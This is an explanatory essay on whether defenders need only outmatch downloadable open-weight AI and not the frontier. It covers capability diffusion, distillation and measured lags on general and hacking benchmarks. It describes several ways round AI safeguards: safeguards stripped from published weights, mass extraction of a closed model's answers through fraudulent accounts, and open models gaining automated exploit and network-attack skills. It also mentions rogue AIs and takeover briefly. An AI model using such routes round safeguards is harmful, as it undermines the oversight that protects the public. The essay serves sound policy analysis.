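# Defending against widely available AI rather than the frontier

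## What does it mean to defend against widely available AI rather than the frontier?

Defending against widely available AI is an approach to preventing AI misuse that measures the threat by the systems anyone can download and run, rather than by the most advanced systems in existence, as others do. Its supporters reason that a criminal or terrorist will normally use a free, unguarded system, and that these systems are some months behind the best ones, so defenders can cope as long as their own AI is better than the free kind. If they are right, the job is large but bounded, because a bank or a health agency has to outmatch a known, published model rather than the strongest AI in the world.

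### Open models, closed models and the lag

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the training process adjusts until the model performs well. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers for download. Lambert (2026) gives Meta's Llama and the Chinese model families Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as examples in *Open Language Models*, and reserves the term "open source" for models whose makers also publish the training data and code. A closed model, such as Claude or GPT, stays on servers that its developer controls, and customers can use it only through an interface.

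For defence, the difference lies in what the developer can still do after release. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the developer of a closed model can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules meant to stop misuse. A developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up all four options. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can close an open one. They add that one person who strips out the safeguards can pass the altered copy on to many others.

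The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not. The diffused level, or capability floor, is the capability that anyone with modest means can obtain without a gatekeeper, and the best open-weight model usually sets it. The lag is the time between when a closed model first has a capability and when an open-weight model matches it. Estimates from 2026 range from three to seven months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted 93 days for the best open-weight model on 3 December. For cybersecurity skills, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found six to seven.

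Not everyone can make equal use of a widely available model. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, so they expect the risk from those models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. Paying a company to run the model is far cheaper. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with the older closed models it compared. But a hosting company can refuse a customer, so access again depends on a company's decision. The diffused level is probably best understood as a range, lower for a person with a laptop and higher for a gang that can rent its own servers.

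A guardian is an AI system, together with the people and institutions around it, that protects others against harmful uses or actions of AI. One example would be a software firm that uses a strong model to find flaws in its code and has engineers fix them. Another would be a health agency that uses AI to spot unusual outbreaks. The definition includes people because somebody still has to fix the flaws a model finds.

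### The argument in four premises

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, gave an early version of the argument. They expected the developers with the most computing power to reach new capabilities first and to stay ahead while older capabilities spread. Those developers could then sell or give away defensive tools, for instance ones that find a software vulnerability before a weaker model can exploit it. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

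1. Most people who would use AI to do harm will use what is freely available.
2. What is freely available trails the frontier.
3. Defenders can use the frontier, or something close to it.
4. A defender with a better system than the attacker's can, for the most part, prevent the harm or contain it.

Therefore guardians need only exceed the diffused level. They need not match the most capable system in existence.

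The fourth premise is easy to leave out, and without it the conclusion does not follow.

Premise 1 rests on the convenience of open-weight models for attackers. A closed developer may notice a customer who is planning an attack and ban the account, but nobody monitors a private copy of an open-weight model. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI-driven attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit powerful offensive capabilities to benign actors.

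Some attackers do not fit the premise, though. AI companies can already see attempts at cyber and biological misuse in the usage data of their closed models, according to The Decoder. A state can also build its own model. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put authoritarian governments first among his worries and suggested that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service. So the premise is most plausible for individuals, gangs and small groups. A more basic question is whether the main danger comes from people with downloaded models or from what the leading models might do themselves.

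Premise 2 depends partly on how many months the gap between frontier and widely available AI lasts. It also depends on why the gap persists, because today's gap won't protect anyone next year unless something keeps reopening it. The usual explanation is that falling costs let latecomers reproduce old capabilities while richer developers move on to new ones. Policy could also change the gap. Controls on advanced chips, or on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), might widen it, and a decision by the leading developers to slow down might close it.

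Supporters of premise 3 have two different advantages in mind, a better model and more computing power behind the same model. In 2024, as TIME reported, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg relied on the second, arguing that if everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more compute can check bad actors with less. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, from August 2026, he wrote that defenders will have more compute and "in some cases" more advanced models. The compute argument would hold even if the lag disappeared, provided that extra copies and longer running time improve protection. Pilz and colleagues made a similar point about fields in which models approach a ceiling and the leaders lose their edge in quality.

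Either way, someone has to give the defenders access. Zuckerberg proposed that developers give the government intermediate versions of a model during training, along with engineers to help secure critical systems. TIME also quoted Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, who objected that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". A defender with stronger AI than everyone it protects also has power over them. The premise also assumes that defenders can trust the frontier model they are given, so doubts about how leading models behave weaken it too.

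Premise 4 matters most, and its hardest tests are in cybersecurity and biology. Whether it holds depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with defending when both sides have similar means. A small lead may be enough where defence is easy, but even a big one may not protect against easy attacks. Pilz and colleagues warned in 2023 that a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Amodei similarly objects that a capable model might help turn a virus into a weapon quickly, using easily obtained materials, while defence against it would take years even in the best case. He still opposes a ban on open-weight models, and wants safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the balance between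 offensive and defensive AI capabilities uncertain.

### Two kinds of target, and the adaptation buffer

The fullest case for focusing on defenses against widely available AI is *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a spring 2025 essay by Helen Toner, a director at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and a former OpenAI board member. Toner starts with an argument she has often heard from people who work on AI safety. They argue that AI is getting better at coding and science, which could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a novel bioweapon. They add that enough people would try, that society cannot reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. Toner accepts all of this but rejects their conclusion that the only answer is to keep such models out of general reach.

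Her reason is that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while reproducing any particular level of performance gets rapidly cheaper once somebody has reached it. Policymakers can therefore aim at two different targets. A frontier target is whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, and a government that wants to know how fast the field is moving can watch a handful of very large computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, whoever holds it, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Misuse calls for a fixed-capability target, because a terrorist who needs a certain level of help is no less dangerous after better models appear.

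Toner explains the trouble with fixed targets through a nuclear analogy. If bombs required less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment, inspectors would begin with a few industrial plants and end up examining anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The actual nuclear regime has never faced that problem. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that enforcement was at least somewhat possible because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, and that it still took decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. With AI, Toner writes, a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. The same policy can make sense for one kind of target but not the other. Export controls on chips cannot stop somebody from stacking eight processors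 in a basement, but they might limit how many organisations can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier model may need.

In place of permanent denial she proposes that society use the delay. She calls it an adaptation buffer: the time between knowing that a dangerous capability is coming and its wide availability. This differs from the lag, because warning can come earlier or later than the first closed model with the capability:

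adaptation buffer = lag + time between the warning and the first closed model

If a capability becomes widely available five months after the first closed model has it, and evaluators see it coming four months before that model appears, defenders get nine months to prepare. If nobody recognises it until two months after the first model appears, they get three. Toner wants to lengthen both the lag and the warning. Developers can delay wide availability by keeping new frontier models private for a while, a modest kind of nonproliferation that she supports. They can also get earlier warning, for example from trials that measure how much a model helps people towards making a bioweapon. In 2025 she judged that the preparation period had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

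The buffer can be used for more than defending with a better model. Toner's list of measures, which she offers as a sketch and not as expert advice, includes many that need no AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, training the operators of critical infrastructure, and planning for recovery after a large cyberattack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already made a similar distinction between changing what AI can do and changing how society copes with it, and urged more attention to the latter.

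She considers speed of use more important than raw capability. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she compared a disaffected teenager, who can try out a new model almost at once, with the operators of American critical infrastructure, who must work through very old code and awkward update schedules. For these operators, a well-designed defensive product that is ready to install may be more useful than the most advanced model. She expects a dangerous transition period even if AI favours defenders in the long run. On this account, defenders must install their protections before attackers catch up, so a six-month lead in capability is not enough if installation takes a year.

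Toner addresses the premises above almost directly in a footnote. She has heard people argue that the frontier is what matters for misuse because frontier models can defend against anything less advanced. They say, for example, that a GPT-6-level system could handle GPT-5-level cyberattacks, or that a newer model's biomedical knowledge could yield vaccines against viruses engineered with an older one. She replies that this can work "to some extent in some cases" and treats it as one element of the buffer strategy, which is a much weaker claim than the four premises imply.

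She also limits her claim. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. The diffused level would then jump without any new release, and the buffer would vanish. Her argument also excludes AI takeover, meaning the loss of human control over AI systems. Societies have long experience of new tools in the hands of bad actors and usually adapt, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adapting over time will help in that case.

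Two rival positions reject different premises. Yoshua Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, wants "defensive AIs to surpass the intelligence of rogue AIs". Rogue AIs here are powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a human intended them to. Such a system may be close to the frontier, so premise 1 fails and the guardians must be the most capable systems. Bengio proposes that a network of independent non-profit laboratories build these guardians in secret, but admits that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably safe. The other position, which Toner attributes to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is to deny malicious actors catastrophic capabilities indefinitely by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. That makes sense if premise 4 fails and no guardian can be relied on once such a capability has spread.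 Toner thinks a serious attempt at indefinite denial would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She also finds that when she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders have time to prepare, which is close to her own proposal.

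## Why do AI capabilities spread, and why might the leaders stay ahead?

AI capabilities spread because training costs fall for everyone at once, and the same fall in costs can let the richest developers stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues worked this out formally in 2023, and the assumptions in their account are a good guide to what might widen or close the gap between those developers and everyone else.

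### One cause, two effects

A developer spends a sum of money, i, on computing power (compute) for training. Hardware turns the money into a number of arithmetic operations, b. Algorithms turn the operations into performance, p, meaning a direct measurement such as how well a language model predicts the next word:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

Pilz and colleagues call the combined function f_c compute efficiency. As chips become cheaper and algorithms improve, f_c rises from year to year, so the same budget yields more performance.

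Suppose it costs $10 million this year to train a model to a certain level of performance. Next year, a smaller sum will be enough to reach that level, so more people will be able to afford it. This is the access effect. A developer who spends $10 million again will get a better model, which is the performance effect. The access effect can be very large. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

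To show both effects together, the paper uses a hypothetical "Capability X" that a model gains once its performance crosses some threshold. It compares three actors: a large investor who spends heavily to advance the frontier; a secondary actor, perhaps a company with a moderate budget, that does not try to lead; and an individual with very little compute. The scenario assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and nobody can use a model they did not train.

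At the start, the large investor, the secondary actor and the individual are all unable to reach Capability X. The large investor can reach it after one round of efficiency gains, the secondary actor after two, and the individual after three. By then the large investor is still ahead, because its budget buys far more than X, and it may already have developed a Capability Y that nobody else has.

### What a capability costs three years later

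Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the algorithmic part of f_c improves. They used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × log F + q

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and q is the quality of the algorithms. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Models within each family share a training recipe but differ in size. Among leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

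At that rate, a capability that first costs $100 million costs about $17 million a year later, $2.8 million after two years and $0.5 million after three. The calculation leaves out cheaper hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts that gain at about 1.3 times a year, and also cites an older, slower estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year. The choice makes a good deal of difference:

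| Years later | Sixfold a year | Sixfold, with cheaper hardware | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $17 million | $13 million | $33 million |
| 2 | $2.8 million | $1.6 million | $11 million |
| 3 | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | $3.7 million |

The true uncertainty is even wider. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because estimates of k differ between the Llama families. They also assume that progress is equally fast for small and very large training runs, but they lacked the data to test this assumption.

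These prices cover only the final training run, by a developer who already knows the best methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. So the final run might cost half a million dollars after three years, but a newcomer would have to pay for much more than that, including a skilled team.

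The same arithmetic gives a rough prediction of the lag. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a follower's training runs were also ten times smaller, it would need about fifteen months to reach the leader's current level at sixfold progress a year. But researchers measured lags of three to seven months in 2026. Either the gap in training runs is smaller than the gap in total spending, or followers have faster ways to catch up than waiting for prices to fall.

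### Ceilings, budgets and secrets

Pilz and colleagues then loosen their assumptions to allow for tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so even the richest developer has almost nothing left to gain. Falling costs still help followers approach the ceiling but no longer improve the leader's performance, so the lead shrinks. A ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice-controlled device that only has to understand a few fixed commands and gains nothing from recognising rarer words.

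Growing budgets can help the leaders stay ahead even as capabilities spread. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. A leader that spends more each year benefits from the extra spending as well as from better chips and algorithms.

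Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, asked which of these forces wins. They compared a developer who always spends $1,000 with one who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times more every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year, so the follower's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. Prediction error falls more and more slowly as compute grows:

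gap in error = A × (3.9^t × C₀)^−0.155 − A × (14^t × C₀)^−0.155

where t is the number of years, C₀ the starting compute and A a constant. The gap widens at first, peaks, and then shrinks towards zero. With these numbers the peak comes a little over three years after the two developers start level. With an older estimate of the returns to compute it takes about ten.

The follower's delay can grow even as the gap in error shrinks. In the same formula, the follower reaches the leader's year-three level only in about year six, and the delay keeps growing after that. Lag in months and difference in performance are separate measures, and a defender could be far ahead on one and barely ahead on the other. Epoch AI describes the actual lag of open models as roughly constant, so the developers of those models are clearly not working with a fixed budget.

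Some of the same researchers have since qualified their forecast. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proved that followers always catch up in the long run on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure without a limit, the lead persists unless the measure grows extremely slowly (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute). The paper gives the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. Because success cannot exceed 100%, this engineer will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants the agent to work unsupervised for as long as possible. That length of time has no natural limit, so this engineer keeps benefiting from the larger model.

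Even a single test can support both conclusions. A model that goes from 99% to 99.9% accuracy gains only 0.9 percentage points, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes. By the paper's estimate, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times more training compute.

For misuse, the right measure depends on what the harmful act requires. Helping a novice make a pathogen, Toner's example, requires a fixed level of capability, but a contest between an attacker's AI and a defender's may depend on their relative capability. Pilz and colleagues note that even a marginal advantage can bring a large reward in zero-sum competition, such as algorithmic trading or a lawsuit. The forecast of convergence covers models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that it applies to models trained by trial and error or on self-generated data, as many leading models now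 are.

Secrecy can widen the lead too. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. But secrets leak when employees change companies, and just knowing that something can be done helps a rival. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. A small academic team came fairly close to its performance within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. Epoch AI still doubts that imitation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, because a new training run takes months and leaders can also copy ideas from followers.

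Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a cycle. A leading developer introduces a new kind of model, as OpenAI did in September 2024 with o1, which reasons at length before answering. Others work out how to build one and close the gap, until the next advance opens it again. If this is right, an average lag can mislead a defender, who may have a comfortable lead just after a breakthrough and almost none a year later. Comparing public models also understates the gap between the best models in existence. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic usually test a model for months before release while Z.ai probably takes days, and that the American companies very likely have far better models in-house.

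### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower learn directly from the leader's model. In its strict form, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next word. Developers of closed models do not show customers those probabilities, so outsiders use a looser form. They send the teacher many questions and train the student to predict its answers word by word.

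Training on a teacher model's answers works much better when they include its reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this by training a small open-weight Llama model on school mathematics. The model scored about 3% after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on written-out reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The benefit was small on a harder set of problems, where the model scored 11% with answers alone and 12% to 16% with reasoning.

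The student needs less compute because the teacher's developer has already done the initial training. According to *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), small distilled models reached competitive performance with up to ten times less training compute. Distillation is normal inside companies, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that developers used it widely to train this year's frontier models.

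How much distillation helps a rival is harder to establish. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it can cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold, if the student model is to keep a broad range of skills. Smaller students keep less. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scores 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A fourfold saving, which is within Epoch AI's range, would reduce a tenfold compute gap to 2.5-fold and cut the predicted wait from fifteen months to about six. That is close to the measured lags, although the inputs are too rough to prove that distillation explains them.

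Developers accused of distillation and their accusers disagree about how important it is, as do outside researchers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It concludes that the developers' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

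In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese models' abilities. He called DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, negligible. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together took 150 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of words), which could meaningfully improve a model. Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used about 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage. But the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. The attempts must be the model's own, so a teacher cannot supply them. By August, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert saw distillation's main use as giving a model a start in a new field, before a long process of further training. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise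 calls distillation "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress.

Both sides have a stake in this dispute: Anthropic competes with these developers and supports export controls against China, and Lambert builds open models. Anthropic has strong evidence of how much the three companies took, but much weaker evidence of how much their models improved as a result. Measuring that improvement would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers. Lambert's point about reinforcement learning seems to me the better guide to where the field is going, but even if he is right, distillation could still save a follower months whenever a new skill appears.

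A model trained on another model's answers also cannot learn from them a skill that the other model refuses to demonstrate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses this to explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 does well on general tests but averaged only 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 76.2% for the leading American models. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting known browser flaws. Anthropic blocks advanced requests of this kind, so Claude's answers would contain few examples to learn from. The explanation is plausible, but a developer could teach the skill in other ways.

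### Published and stolen weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to train it. In the story of Capability X, the individual had to wait for a third round of efficiency gains. If the secondary actor publishes its model after the second round, the individual gets X the same day. The date that matters to a defender is therefore when the best-equipped developer willing to publish reaches a capability, which can be years before an ordinary person could afford to train a model that has it.

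Companies' willingness to publish their models changes with business and politics. Epoch AI recounts that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. If a few companies kept their best models closed too, the capabilities of widely available AI could stall even as training costs kept falling.

Pilz and colleagues warn that a competitor, a state or a major terrorist group could steal the parameters of a leading model. The thief would have frontier capability without any lag, but might well keep the copy private, in which case the capability available to the public would not change. Defenders who had prepared only for the best public model would then face an attacker with a model as capable as their own.

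### Models that gain abilities after release

A published model can also become more capable later. Developers first train a base model to predict a huge amount of text, which takes a lot of compute. They then use example answers and reinforcement learning to turn it into a useful assistant or agent. They can repeat or extend this second stage, called post-training, without training a new base model.

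Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. In the announcement, the company wrote, "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) describes the release as a bet that intensive post-training could improve coding and cybersecurity without a larger underlying model.

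The bet succeeded, most of all in offensive skills. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares the two versions. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a known software flaw, the score rose from 77.2 to 84.5. On ExploitGym, which tests whether it can turn flaws into working attacks, the number of tasks solved within two hours rose from 29 to 105 out of 869. The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, well above Kimi K3's. Z.ai says that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". So open-weight models soon gained this skill, even if refusals by American models had kept it out of distilled data.

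GLM-5.2 was already public, under a licence that lets anyone modify it, when Z.ai improved it. Another group could have tried the same with a downloaded copy. Few could have succeeded, because the model has 753 billion parameters and large-scale reinforcement learning needs its own tasks, infrastructure and expertise. But a well-funded group would not have had to pay for the base model. A safety test on the day of release therefore gives a lower limit on what a published model may eventually be able to do.

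Toner worried that a new technique might suddenly make public models much better at hacking. In this case, no single new technique was necessary. Lambert attributes the gains to more compute and a larger, more varied set of training tasks, both of which any sufficiently equipped developer can increase. Z.ai has since published the weights of GLM-5.3 too, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows about 410,000 downloads in a month.

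## How far behind the frontier are the models anyone can download?

By most measurements from the second half of 2026, the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The lag is longer on tests with secret questions, and about a year for models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, its GLM-5.3 model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but trailed both on ExploitBench.

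### General ability

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. For the first five months of 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The extra month is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the first average covers nearly three years and the second covers only five months.

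Epoch calculates the lag in months by first finding the best open-weight model available on each day. It then finds the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better, counts the days since, and averages the results. To judge significance, Epoch recalculates the index many times from randomly resampled benchmark scores, and treats the open-weight model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open-weight model can therefore count as having caught up with a closed model that is probably still better. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

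The lag also varies widely around the average. In the index data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 on its release on 16 June. Closed models had passed that level seven months earlier, and Claude Fable 5 was 10.5 points ahead. A month later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, 5 points behind Fable 5. Closed models had passed that score a little over four months earlier, so this one release cut the lag by more than a third.

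Some abilities reach open-weight models more slowly than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models answered questions about photos of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

### Public and secret questions

Developers can read the questions in public benchmarks and may train on them by accident, or deliberately train on similar ones. Either can raise a model's score more than its skill. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and suspects that open-weight developers tune their models harder for the public ones.

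One way to estimate the lag is to measure the time between a closed model first crossing a certain score on a benchmark, say 50%, and an open-weight model doing the same. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several such thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Based on about 110 crossings on 17 benchmarks, the estimated lag in 2026 is 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. On both, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

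The private figure may be somewhat too high. OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and that access could have helped a closed model cross some thresholds early. Testers who want to keep their questions secret also tend to run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose setup errors can lower the models' scores.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem by running the model on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a private test called PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. These are some of its results, in per cent:

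| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (cyber, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GPT-5.5 is 6 points ahead of GLM-5.2 on the public software test and 36 points ahead on the private one. The public gap is smaller partly because scores on that test, SWE-Bench Verified, are already close to the maximum, which leaves less room for differences. Comparing odds (successes divided by failures) corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one, which fits the suspicion about tuning. But Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, which does not fit that suspicion.

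Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Across all subjects, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals, but calls it naive to explain their success that way. He finds their models less robust in use, especially in long sessions, and far behind on a few unfamiliar tests. He also notes that the tasks developers compete on change every 12 to 18 months. Developers of open-weight models can buy last year's training tasks at a steep discount, so they do best on subjects the leaders have already worked on for a while. Lambert expects them to struggle more in newer areas such as accounting, law and healthcare,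 which have little public data and few good tests. Cloutier and colleagues also warn against measuring the gap over several years with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

### Hacking

Misuse depends on particular skills more than on general ability, and governments have measured hacking closely. AISI based its July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from ones that a data analyst with little security knowledge might solve to ones for experts with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

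The second was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. The gap had still narrowed since AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, which showed a lag of six to ten months.

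AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. A model that stalls halfway may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or may lose track of a long plan. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, points to the second problem. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on Irregular's suite of multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to do so. It solved nothing in a harder suite of open-ended research on real targets. Irregular thinks the strongest closed models are ahead mainly because they work more reliably over long periods, and less because they know more about security.

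Kimi K3 came close to the frontier in general ability but was much further behind in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, significantly below the leading American models. The benchmark has 41 tasks and gives partial credit for progress towards a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. In AISI's 32-step network attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

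Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. An attacker who can try again may care less about the average attempt than about the best one. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. That estimate rests on a single success. The simulation also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas an attacker on a real network would probably not get ten undetected attempts.

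In July, AISI cautioned that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 soon repeated it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis published in September, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. This was within five months of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview. Barry estimated a longer lag of six to seven months by comparing GLM-5.3's overall score on Epoch's cyber index with those of past closed models. The estimates differ partly because Anthropic looked at when a kind of ability first reappeared, whereas Epoch looked at when the open-weight model reached the same overall level.

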